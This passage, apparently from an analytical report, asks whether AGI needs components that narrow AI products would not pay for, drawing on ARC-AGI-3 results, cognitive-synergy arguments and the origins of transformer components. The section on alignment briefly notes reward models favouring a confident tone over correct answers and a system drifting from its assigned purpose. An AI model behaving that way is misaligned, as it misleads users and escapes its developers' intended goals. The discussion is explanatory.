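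The model mattered as well. Changing the harness added about 37 points to Astra's score, but Astra was already about 55 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard harness. The gap between the two models with OpenAI's context management is harder to interpret. OpenAI's article on the July result is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

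Astra's standard score allows comparison with other models under the same conditions, while its higher score shows what a customer can get from the whole product. The higher score is evidence that engineering for ordinary customers can also help a system cope with unfamiliar problems. The ARC-AGI-3 paper had predicted something similar in the spring, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a technique that outsiders applied to a model and which OpenAI later built into o1.

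Astra now learns these games efficiently by human standards. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran on OpenAI's system.

Businesses with narrow needs have good reason to pay for this component wherever data is scarce. A factory may have only three photographs of a rare defect, and a doctor may have seen only a few cases of a rare disease. The ARC-AGI-3 paper notes that today's reasoning models work best where they have broad knowledge of the field and an exact way to check their answers. Both are expensive to provide, so a system that needed less of either would save money in many industries. Businesses are therefore likely to fund its use, although each would still want the savings in its own field.

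### World models for physical action

A world model takes the present situation and a proposed action and predicts what will happen next. A robot can use one to test ten ways of lifting a cup before it moves. But small errors accumulate. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a 100-step prediction has about a 37% chance of being right at every step. Robots therefore have to keep checking their predictions against what they see.

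Waymo's driverless taxis must predict where nearby cars and pedestrians will go. Better predictions are commercially valuable even if the same software could never do unrelated tasks, such as household chores.

General-purpose models have done poorly at physical prediction. Khoja and Hiscott cited Meta's IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones in videos. The best models in 2025 did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to bring large improvements. Yann LeCun, who has since founded a company to pursue world models, had argued that the field might need more fundamental advances.

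Results from late 2026 show rapid progress in some physical tasks and very little in others. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 dishwasher trials, they loaded five dishes in total. When they did move a box onto a shelf, the robot pressed it between its palms instead of gripping it.

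Poor grasping may also come from the robot's controls, so it doesn't prove that the models lack a good world model. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, the company Robocurve gave Astra better control software without changing the model. Astra then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five, and the median time fell from 16.6 to 4 minutes. Ordinary robotics engineering can therefore make a general model better at physical work.

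Of the seven candidates, this one has some of the most obvious narrow buyers, including carmakers, warehouses and hospitals. Together they could plausibly pay for most of the development, although each needs only part of the result. A driverless taxi, for example, doesn't need to predict how cloth folds. AGI as this report defines it needs to understand the physical world well enough to do mental work, but it doesn't need to handle objects.

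### Self-improvement

The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes a simple self-improvement loop. A model writes new problems in some field and tries to solve them, a separate program checks the answers, and the developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. They can repeat the process over millions of problems. The loop depends on the checker, because a model that trains on its own mistakes may get worse.

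The rules of a game determine who won, which provides a perfect check on a program's results. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, learned by playing against itself, which its developers preferred to writing down expert advice. Builders of a narrow system can therefore use self-improvement, and may well choose to, if results in its field are easy to check.

AGI might need to be able to do the research required to build its successor. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system that could do all such research without people "Recursive AI". They list it separately from AGI, so AGI doesn't need this component under their definition. Whether AGI needs it under this report's definition is less clear, because AI research is one of the many cognitive tasks that people do.

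Automating part of this research might speed up the whole only a little. For illustration, suppose an AI system could instantly do the work that now takes 25% of a laboratory's working time. If the other 75% still took as long as before and could not run in parallel, the whole project would be about 1.33 times as fast (1/0.75). The speedup would be smaller if the system took time or needed correction, and larger if it also helped people with the rest.

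Ordinary software companies already pay for coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and AI researchers can use the same tools. A drug company might pay for software that designs better models of proteins. But it would stop paying for improvements once its protein model was good enough, and it would have no reason to automate the design of the next general-purpose model. The companies that want to automate that are mostly the ones trying to build AGI.

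### Self-chosen goals and curiosity

The phrase "self-chosen goals" covers three abilities that buyers may value very differently. A system might choose intermediate goals, such as finding a key to open a door. It might explore because the information could be useful later. Or it might choose its own final purpose.

Engineers can produce a simple form of curiosity by rewarding a program for surprise:

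total reward = task reward + *b* × prediction error

Here *b* sets how much reward the program gets for finding something it failed to predict. As the program learns how a place works, its errors shrink, so it gets more reward by going somewhere new. A well-known weakness of the formula is that a screen of random static never becomes predictable, so a program could keep collecting the reward just by watching it. Better versions reward the program for learning something, which it can't do from static.

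Limited curiosity is useful in many narrow products. A robot vacuum has to explore an unfamiliar home before it can clean it efficiently, and a music service can learn more about a listener by occasionally playing something unexpected. The computer game *The Sims* goes further, with a "free will" setting that lets characters choose their own actions. Players enjoy the unpredictability, but the game's designers decided in advance which needs the characters would have.

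ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that models can choose their own goals. The paper describes goal-setting as finding desirable future states through an agent's "own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". But each model's instructions include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model has to discover what winning means in each game, which is difficult, but the testers have already chosen its purpose. Astra's scores are therefore evidence only that it can infer a goal and set intermediate ones.

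A business has little reason to buy a system that is free to change its final purpose. An accounting program that abandoned tax returns for another goal would be less useful than one with no goals of its own. OpenAI appears to expect customers to want a system whose purpose stays fixed. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, it described the system as its "most aligned model" and told customers they could delegate tasks to it with more confidence.

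Buyers may still want AI systems to have a great deal of independence. A drug company could ask a system to find a molecule that blocks a particular protein. It could give the system more freedom by asking for a treatment for a particular disease, and more still by letting it choose the disease. Company boards already give human chief executives this kind of freedom, but they set limits and can dismiss someone who ignores them. Buyers would probably want the same control over an AI system, so there could be demand for systems that make very broad choices within an assigned purpose.

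The next version of the ARC tests, ARC-AGI-4, may provide better evidence on such choices. According to Faisal, it will concentrate on tasks that require new ideas and is planned to launch in early 2027. Success would show that a system can invent something when asked, but not by itself that the system had decided the problem was worth solving.

Free choice of final purpose comes closest to passing the component test, because almost no narrow buyer would pay for it. The critic must also show that AGI needs it, which is much harder. A system could do most of people's mental work while always serving someone else's purposes. *AGI past and future* includes autonomous intentions in its definition of AGI, but AGI can be defined without them.

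The critic's best reply is that the three abilities may be inseparable. People keep learning for decades without anyone setting them exercises, and the drive that makes this possible may also lead them to form purposes of their own. If so, every workable AGI design might need a drive that most buyers would pay to avoid. Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games on request is some evidence that the abilities can be separated, although a game lasting a few hundred moves is a poor test of learning that continues for decades.

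### Stable goals and alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. One common method begins by asking people to compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model to give each answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

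If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability is about 73%, and for a two-point difference it is about 88%. The developers then train the original model to produce answers that score well. The method can go wrong when the scores reward something that only resembles what people want, such as a confident tone instead of a correct answer.

Narrow products have the same problem. In 2012, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks, which had rewarded misleading titles, and began to favour videos that people kept watching. Watch time was also an imperfect measure of what viewers wanted, but the change shows that a company selling a narrow service can have a commercial reason to work on alignment.

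AGI needs some goal stability to be useful, because a system that works on a project for months must not drift away from it. But a system could steadily pursue a harmful goal and still be AGI. To be safe, AGI must also be aligned with human intentions, whether or not a system needs alignment to qualify as AGI.

The most difficult form of stability is keeping the same goals while the system learns new things or helps to redesign itself. Most narrow products avoid this problem because their engineers fix the goal and replace the software when it needs to change. YouTube's ranking program, for example, doesn't need goals that would stay the same if it learned to do science. Buyers of narrow AI will pay for systems that follow instructions, but they have little reason to pay for goals that remain stable through open-ended learning. The case for a component that AGI needs and narrow AI doesn't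 is therefore strongest for systems that must keep their goals stable while they continually learn and improve themselves.

The table below gives the verdicts on all seven candidates.

| Candidate | Bare use | Preferred use | Funded use | Does AGI need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning and long-term memory | Yes | Yes, within one field | Doubtful beyond one field | Yes, but perhaps without changing weights |
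| Long-range planning | Yes | Yes, where conditions change often | Possible, with a series of buyers | Yes, but perhaps not as a separate planner |
| Abstraction from few examples | Yes | Yes, where data is scarce | Likely | Yes |
| World models for physical action | Yes | Yes | Likely for most physical work | Partly, since AGI need not have a body |
| Self-improvement | Yes | Yes, where results are easy to check | Doubtful for research on general models | Disputed |
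| Self-chosen goals and curiosity | Yes | Yes, within an assigned purpose | No, for free choice of final purpose | Disputed for final purposes |
| Stable goals and alignment | Yes | Yes, for a fixed task | Doubtful under open-ended learning | Stability yes; alignment for safety |

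## Could the part that is not shared be the way the components work together?

Narrow products could use all seven of the candidates above, at least in a limited form. AGI might still be a mostly separate project if the hard part is integration, which means making the components work as one system. Suppose that AGI needs ten components, that each takes 10 units of work to build, and that narrow AI developers build all ten. Engineers must then connect every component to every other, making 45 connections in all. If each connection takes 1 unit, the whole project takes 145 units, and narrow AI developers have done 69% of the work. At 10 units per connection, the project takes 550 units and their share falls to 18%.

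The component test gives the same result in both cases because every component has a narrow use. The test covers only parts that a team can build and test separately, so it cannot measure how much work it takes to connect them.

### The core AGI hypothesis

In 2014 Goertzel gave the name "core AGI hypothesis" to the belief that creating and studying systems with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from creating and studying narrower ones. He reports that most researchers at the AGI conferences have worked from some version of this idea. People who took up AGI after the recent successes of neural networks tend to expect to reach it through small improvements to current systems.

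The hypothesis doesn't specify what the difference is, and Goertzel's answer starts from the human mind. He describes a model that AGI researchers and cognitive scientists compiled from the research literature. It has separate modules for perception, movement, working memory and two kinds of long-term memory. The modules exchange information constantly, much of it through working memory, and he thinks these exchanges are part of what makes people intelligent. Good memory and eyesight would be little help to a cook who couldn't use them together. A cook who smells burning has to remember what is in the oven, drop the current task and find a cloth within seconds.

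In NARS, the AGI system Pei Wang has developed over several decades, reasoning, learning and planning are aspects of a single process instead of separate modules. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation to the environment using limited resources. In a general system, processing time used for planning is unavailable for perception or memory, so the system needs a way to keep deciding what deserves attention. A component that runs alone in its own product doesn't face that problem. For example, a route planner in a navigation app can use all the processing time its designers allow.

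### Tricky cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) begin *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* by noting that researchers can think of plausible tests for finished AGI, such as having a robot earn a university degree on the same terms as other students. Researchers have found it much harder to agree on a test that would show that a system is 25% or 50% of the way there.

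Their explanation builds on what they call cognitive synergy, the idea that human-level AGI depends on several components helping one another. They illustrate it with an AGI that needs ten components. A system with eight would be dramatically impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything. They treat the ten neat parts as a simplification and expect many routes to AGI, but they think each route would show roughly this pattern.

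Some arithmetic shows how much synergy the illustration requires. If each of ten components contributes its own tenth of the system's value, a system with six of them has 60% of the full value. If the value comes equally from every pair of components working together, six components provide a third of it, because they contain 15 of the 45 pairs. If it comes equally from every group of five, six components provide only about 2%, because they contain 6 of the 252 groups.

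| Components in place | Each works alone | Value comes from pairs | Value comes from groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| 7 | 70% | 47% | 8% |
| 6 | 60% | 33% | 2% |

Only the last column resembles what Goertzel and Wigmore describe. If components mostly help one another in pairs, a system with six components would still be worth a third as much as the complete system, and someone would probably buy it.

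Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger claim, that cognitive synergy is "tricky", meaning that it depends sensitively on the details of how the system is built. On this view, for any given task there is some program that is much simpler than any six of the ten AGI components and does the task better than those six. They suggest this might be true because components that must cooperate may be harder to build than components that work alone, and may also have to be more complicated, since each has to cope with whatever the others send it. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog, their own AGI project, where preparing a process to work closely with others usually took more effort than preparing a similar one for a narrow application.

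If this view of components is right, connecting them is not the only problem. The kind of planner AGI needs would work in a warehouse, but the warehouse company would always prefer a simpler one. Narrow AI businesses would then develop ten components that have the same names as the ones AGI needs but are designed in ways that don't suit it.

#### Why no task would measure progress

Their conclusion about testing follows in four steps:

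1. Someone proposes a task as a test of partial progress, such as the challenge that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee.
2. If synergy is tricky, some narrow program does the task better than a partial AGI, and is simpler.
3. A team that wants a high score will therefore build the narrow program.
4. A high score is then no sign of a partial AGI, and a real partial AGI would probably score badly.

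The same steps apply to any other task, so no single task can measure progress. Goertzel and Wigmore add that researchers disagree about which tests a narrow program could pass, and that the only way to find out is for many people to try hard for a long time.

A participant in a mailing-list discussion of the post suggested using many tasks at once as a remedy. Goertzel replied that the ranking of two systems would depend on how the examiner weighted the tasks. Publishing the list of tasks would add another weakness, because a team could write one narrow program per task and a switch to choose between them.

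Keeping the tasks secret prevents a system from passing by switching between narrow programs built for each task. Goertzel and Wigmore list learning an arbitrary video game from experience among the tests that some researchers would expect a narrow program to pass, and ARC-AGI-3 now tests something close to this. The harness that researchers had tailored to a few of its public games did not help on a game they had not prepared it for. A hidden test can measure an ability that a collection of narrow programs lacks, although people may still disagree about how much of AGI that ability represents.

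The AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who broadly agreed with Goertzel and Wigmore, proposed examining how a system had acquired its skills. A coffee-making robot would impress him only if it had worked up to making coffee by learning. Goertzel objected that a team could program the finished skill and have the robot reveal it gradually. An examiner with access to the code could presumably detect this.

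Goertzel and Wigmore advise AGI developers not to worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since two thirds of an AGI may be as little use as two thirds of a brain. If so, dull intermediate results may not help an investor decide whether to keep funding a project. Suppose one AGI project in ten has the right design, and right and wrong designs alike have a 90% chance of producing dull results at the halfway stage. After seeing dull results, the investor should still put the chance of a right design at one in ten. Goertzel and Wigmore say they would be delighted to have a good test, for this reason among others.

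Brains are also a mixed example. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from a patient named Henry Molaison. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories and needed care for the rest of his life, but he could still hold a conversation and do crosswords. Losing one important component left him badly impaired in some activities and nearly normal in others, which looks more like the pairs column than the groups of five.

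### Engineering reasons to expect a separate project

Peter Voss, who helped choose the name AGI, makes the more practical argument in his essay for Towards Data Science that a narrow system works largely because of its designer's intelligence. In a machine learning project, people choose and label the data, pick a design and adjust its settings until the product works. The product reflects their decisions but lacks their ability to make them. A company with a hundred successful narrow products may therefore have built nothing that could develop another.

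He also thinks that developers cannot just take narrow systems and add the features they lack, such as learning from a single example or monitoring their own reasoning. He objects to the usual engineering preference for separate, interchangeable modules, which he considers the opposite of what AGI requires. Developers can go in the other direction, he says, and often do, by turning an AGI-like design into a narrow application.

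Adding new abilities to existing language models has had mixed results. Step-by-step reasoning was a large new ability, and it didn't require starting over. Long-term memory has gone less well: developers have given chatbots notes and searchable records, but GPT-5 still scored zero for memory storage.

Voss's worry about incompatible designs is now weaker in one respect. Goertzel mentions that GPT-4 could use Wolfram Alpha, a program for calculation and factual questions. The model can write a query, receive the answer and continue, so nobody has to make the internal workings of the two systems compatible. If a language model can act as a hub, the opening example needs only nine connections, one between the hub and each of the other components, instead of 45. At 10 units per connection, the whole project takes 190 units, and narrow AI supplies 53% of it instead of 18%.

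A hub suits some kinds of cooperation better than others. It can easily send a sum to a calculator and wait for the answer. But the cook in the burning kitchen needs perception, memory and movement to affect one another many times a second, and written messages would be slow for that.

### The first-step fallacy

Even if components combine easily, progress on narrow tasks may be a poor measure of the distance left to AGI. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied it to the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a continuum that ends in AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

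In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that lead AI researchers to be overconfident. The first is that progress in narrow AI is a step towards general AI. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which people had all described as steps towards much more general AI. She agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense.

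Expert systems, a commercial success of the early 1980s, applied rules that specialists had written down from their own work. They often failed in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out everyday knowledge that the specialists used without realizing it. Adding more rules about a specialty such as medicine would not have supplied that knowledge.

The fallacy is to treat success at a narrow task as sufficient evidence of progress towards general intelligence, but narrow work can still contribute to that progress. Mitchell's examples have turned out differently from one another. Deep Blue's specialised chess hardware was of little use to programs for other purposes, while OpenAI developed GPT-3's basic design into the much more general models that followed. In 2021 the grounds for calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence looked similar to those people had for saying the same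 about Deep Blue. Telling the cases apart would have required asking whether the method would keep working as tasks became more varied.

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is treating the name of a program's part as evidence of what it can do. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND". He suggested renaming the part "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it had anything to do with understanding. Mitchell sees the same problem in the names of tests, since a program can do well on a "reading comprehension" dataset by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. Names can also mislead when comparing lists of components. If a warehouse scheduler and a future AGI both contain something called a planner, the shared name is not evidence that work on one will help to build the other.

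### Can narrow AI broaden into general AI?

Some researchers have expected the components to be fairly easy to combine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to start with perception and movement, which evolution had refined for far longer than abstract reasoning. He expected that machines built up from these skills would eventually be combined with the reasoning programs that other researchers were developing. He thought the practical skills would provide the everyday knowledge that the reasoning programs lacked, so integration would help to solve the common-sense problem rather than adding a new one.

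Ray Kurzweil expected narrow AI to broaden steadily until it merged into general AI. McDermott criticised his wider forecast in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Goertzel answered both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Goertzel rejected McDermott's arguments against the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed people. But he thought Kurzweil had described only one plausible future, in which the first human-level AI is a computer emulation of a human brain. He offered another, in which AI systems quite unlike people learn in virtual worlds.

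Brain emulation would avoid the integration problem, because an accurate copy of a brain would include the way its parts work together, even if nobody understood it. Kurzweil's main scenario could therefore come true without showing that narrow products broaden into AGI. In *Ben Goertzel*, Goertzel says that building such products is worthwhile and teaches people a lot, but will not by itself lead to a thinking machine. He acknowledges that many AI researchers believe it eventually will.

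Much of this disagreement depends on whether narrow systems succeed because of methods made for one task or general methods adapted to it. In the early 2010s it was reasonable to see chess programs, translation software and driverless cars as products of fast computers and tricks invented for each task. On that view, the field would be like a mathematician who proves one famous theorem after another without getting any closer to building a machine that can prove theorems.

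Some methods of that period were already much more general than their applications. In some problems, the aim is to break as few rules as possible, such as when scheduling exams so that few students have a clash. Many of these problems take too long to solve exactly, so researchers used to look for a good approximate method for each type. In 2008 the computer scientist Prasad Raghavendra showed that a single method achieves the best possible guarantee for a very large class of them, provided that an unproven conjecture is true. Machine learning offered less formal examples. A programmer with no training in linguistics could build a program to analyse sentences, because the learning method was general and only the data and the tuning were specific to language.

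Someone still has to adapt a general method, so Voss's point about the designer's intelligence holds, but the method leaves less for the designer to do. The existence of general methods also means that most machine learning research could be irrelevant to AGI while a small share of it supplied much of what AGI needs.

### If nine parts out of ten exist, is AGI near?

People who think AI lacks only one major component often conclude that AGI is close. If a machine needs ten parts and engineers have worked out nine, it may seem that little work remains.

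A simple model gives a reason for more caution. Suppose that researchers work on all ten parts at once, that each part takes 20 years on average, and that an unfinished part has the same chance of being finished each year, however long people have worked on it. The expected time until nine parts are finished is about 39 years, and the tenth is expected to take another 20, so about a third of the expected total time remains when 90% of the parts are done.

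That calculation treats every part as equally difficult. Researchers tend to solve the easier problems first, and the last part may turn out to be several parts. On the other hand, solving the first nine may make the tenth easier to find. Researchers can test an idea for long-term memory today by adding it to a capable language model, whereas a researcher in 1990 would have had to build almost everything else first. Large investments also shorten the wait, and investors have more reason to fund the last part than they had to fund the first.

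When the last part arrives is a separate question from how much value it adds. The last of ten parts raises value from 50% to 100% of the total if value comes from groups of five, but only from 90% to 100% if each part works alone.

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI, disagreed about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might be enough for one project to build an AI that improved itself rapidly and left everyone else behind. He pointed to human evolution, in which a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a species that could reach the Moon. Hanson, who sees intelligence as a large collection of mostly specialised tools, expected many small improvements spread across many organisations, so that no single part could matter so much.

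The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI would probably exist first and would already have large effects. If a part is missing, people build the best substitute they can and sell what they have. He also questioned the comparison with apes, because evolution had not selected them for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage. This makes a hidden jump less likely.

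Christiano's argument is more convincing for parts that have crude substitutes. A searchable diary, for example, is a poor replacement for long-term memory, but it does some of the same things. A way of making ten components cooperate may have no crude substitute, as Goertzel and Wigmore propose.

### Partial systems that sold

Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration implies that a system with only six of the ten components would be almost useless. GPT-4 provides a rough check, since it scored above zero on six of the ten components that Hendrycks and colleagues list. Large numbers of people still paid for it, and many used it for work. People also paid for GPT-5, which scored above zero on nine components.

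Both counts come to six by coincidence, and the two lists count different things. Hendrycks and colleagues measured abilities, while Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind subsystems that engineers build and connect. A score of zero means only that the model failed certain tests. But each generation of language models since GPT-3 has found customers, although every one lacked abilities that most people have. These sales are hard to reconcile with the idea that incomplete general systems can hardly do anything.

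In a comment under the 2011 post, a reader asked about the Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress a large text file. Goertzel replied that people could make moderate progress on it by improving the statistics of existing programs, but that this wouldn't bring them much closer to AGI. He said dramatic progress would be extremely hard, and progress in between might be impossible.

Compression and prediction are closely related. An ideal compressor that gives the next word a probability *p* needs

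−log₂ *p* bits

to store it. If it thinks the word has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it needs about 10 bits, and if it thinks the chance is 1 in 2, it needs only one. Every improvement in predicting the next word therefore allows better compression. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so their developers have spent years improving almost the same statistics that Goertzel dismissed. They found plenty of stages in between, and the models became more useful along the way.

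In 2015 Goertzel wrote that nobody had yet achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with networks that had no explicit symbols. In 2023 he said that part of this was no longer true, because language models handled complex language quite well.

Sharp jumps in test scores don't necessarily show synergy. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 55 points on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, only two months later. But the test's formula squares efficiency, which exaggerates changes in it. A system that finishes every level but uses 3.6 times as many actions as people scores about 8%, which was Sol's score, while one that uses 1.26 times as many scores about 63%, which was Astra's. A jump of 55 points can therefore come from using about a third as many actions. That is a large improvement in two months, but it doesn't require adding a component that the earlier system lacked.

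### What if language models are not partial AGIs?

Goertzel can accept all this evidence and still deny that it bears on synergy. He classes the language models of 2023 as closed-scope systems and argues that improving them bit by bit is not a practical way to reach human-level AGI. On that reading, GPT-4 was the simpler program that tricky synergy predicts, which beats any partial AGI at the tasks people choose to test, rather than six tenths of an AGI. He observes that language models have done things that many experts thought required overall human-level competence, and he and Wigmore had warned that tests would fail in this way.

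Many researchers share his doubt about the route. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about scaling, so respondents could have answered "unlikely" because they thought one component was missing, the components didn't work together, or the whole approach was wrong. The survey also came before the large gains of 2026 on unfamiliar games.

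The weakness of this reply is that if every useful system counts as a clever narrow one, no commercial success could be evidence against tricky synergy. Goertzel also thinks it plausible that language models could be a significant component of a human-level AGI. If he is right, at least one major component has sold extremely well on its own, and the remaining dispute is about how much work it would take to combine it with the others.

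Developers could measure that directly by adding two parts to a system separately and then together. Let *V* be the system's score. The synergy between parts A and B is

*V*(both) − *V*(A only) − *V*(B only) + *V*(neither).

Suppose an office assistant completes 20% of its tasks with neither a long-term memory nor a planner, 30% with only the memory and 35% with only the planner. If the two parts help independently, the assistant should complete 45% with both. If it completes 80%, the extra 35 points come from the way they work together. Neuropsychologists can rarely separate these effects in patients, because a problem with planning may come from damage in many places. Goertzel noted in the discussion of his post that it is much easier to look inside an AI system, change something and see what happens.

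The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a crude version of the calculation, with the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra as one part and OpenAI's context management as the other. Context management added 30.5 points to Sol's score. If the two improvements were independent, it should also add 30.5 points to Astra's, bringing it to 93.2%. Astra scored 99.9% with it, so the synergy is at most 6.7 points. This is weak evidence, because Sol's two scores may not be comparable and Astra could not have scored much higher however large the synergy was.

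Long-term memory would be a better test, because current models most clearly lack it. A developer could add it to a model and then measure its performance on tasks that don't seem to need it, such as a new kind of mathematics problem. Small gains there would suggest that memory is one more useful component. If performance rose sharply on tasks of all kinds, Goertzel and Wigmore would have good evidence for synergy. If the developer first had to redesign the whole model, Voss would have a better case that AGI needs its own architecture.

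## Where did the components of today's most general systems come from?

Voss's claim about architecture concerns systems that nobody has built yet. But general-purpose models already exist, and one can ask whether the inventors of each component wanted to perform a narrow task, build general intelligence, or do something else.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the designs of their best models secret, so an open model is easier to examine. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and estimates that it trails the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. The larger version has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers. DeepSeek trained it to predict text using 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then used reinforcement learning to improve its answers.

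The best evidence of an inventor's purpose is the task they tried first and the reasons they gave in print. It can't reveal private ambitions. A researcher who hopes to build thinking machines may publish on translation because translation has a standard test.

### Graphics processors

Neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor runs instructions more or less one at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does thousands of simple multiplications at once. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that engineers introduced GPUs in the 1970s for video games and film animation, and that researchers began training neural networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and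 four GPUs.

Several laboratories tried to build special hardware for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker thinks these attempts failed because there was no consumer market to pay for them. Gamers provided that market for GPUs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits competition in the games business with lowering GPU prices, and reports that GPUs sped up training by a factor of 50 or more. According to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), NVIDIA and ATI were already marketing GPUs for general computing as well as games before Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever used them for their image-recognition network.

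People who wanted neither narrow AI nor AGI therefore paid for much of the work of developing this component, but NVIDIA now designs its most profitable chips for AI.

### Backpropagation

A network starts with random weights. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, training lowers that weight slightly. DeepSeek's developers repeated this calculation for all the weights across trillions of tokens.

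Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963 and lists reinventions in 1976 and 1988. Some of the early work was about flight paths and how rounding errors build up in long calculations. The psychologist David Rumelhart, who helped popularise the method in the 1980s, wanted to model the human mind.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs then used it for a narrow task, reading handwritten postcodes. By the late 1990s, banks were using the group's networks to read several million cheques a day. The trained network could read only characters, but the training method worked equally well for other data. This commercial success didn't persuade most AI researchers, who took up deep neural networks only when faster hardware arrived.

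### Predicting the next word

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. In the 1970s, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM developed statistical language models for speech recognition. Their program looked for the sentence *W* with the highest value of

P(sound | *W*) × P(*W*).

"The bank raised its rates" and "the bank razed its rates" sound identical, so the first term can't separate them. The second term favors "raised" because people write that sentence far more often.

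Around 1990, IBM researchers used the same formula for translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound. Developers of translation systems later trained their language models on enormous amounts of text. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) notes that the winning English-to-German system in a 2014 contest used language models trained on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. OpenAI later took most of GPT-3's training text from the same archive.

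Early language models mostly counted short sequences of words and could not write a coherent page. AGI developers took an objective and a source of data from this work, but very little code.

### Residual connections

Adding layers should make a network more capable, but beyond a certain depth it used to make training worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, compared networks that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A plain network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18, 28.5% against 27.9%. They then added shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers past it and add it to the output:

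output = *F*(input) + input.

The layers now only had to learn a correction, *F*, and could leave the input unchanged by setting the correction to zero. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. The team then trained a 152-layer network, and a combination of such networks won the main image-recognition contest of 2015.

They worked on image recognition at Microsoft Research but expected the principle to apply to other problems. DeepSeek uses a more elaborate version that carries four parallel streams past each layer and mixes them. Unrestricted mixing made training unstable. For example, if each of 61 layers amplified a signal by 10%, the signal would end up about 335 times as strong. *DeepSeek-V4* prevents this by making each row and column of the mixing grid add up to 1, with no negative entries.

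### Attention and the transformer

Neural translation programs of 2014 converted each sentence into a single list of numbers and wrote the translation from that list, but they did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) described a method, called attention, that lets the program use every source word again before writing each new one. The program scores the source words for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and uses a weighted average of the information about the words. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. On a standard English-to-French test, attention raised the translation score from 17.8 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale.

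Those programs still read words one after another, which made little use of the GPU's ability to do many things at once. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the sequential part and relied on attention alone. In their transformer, every word attends directly to every other, so a GPU can process all the positions at once during training. The larger of their two models trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs and beat the best earlier English-to-German system by more than two points.

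"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, is about translation. Residual connections and several other parts of the transformer came from earlier work. The paper also tests the transformer on grammatical analysis and describes plans to try it on images, audio and video. The goal was clearly a method with many uses, but the paper doesn't present it as a route to AGI.

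DeepSeek combines the transformer with a mixture of experts. For each token, the model picks six of the 384 small networks in each expert layer and also uses one that is always active. It uses only about 3% of its weights at a time, which saves a great deal of computation. Researchers tried an early mixture of experts on speech sounds in 1991, and a Google team that included Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, later developed a much larger one for language modelling and translation.

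#### How much did each component matter?

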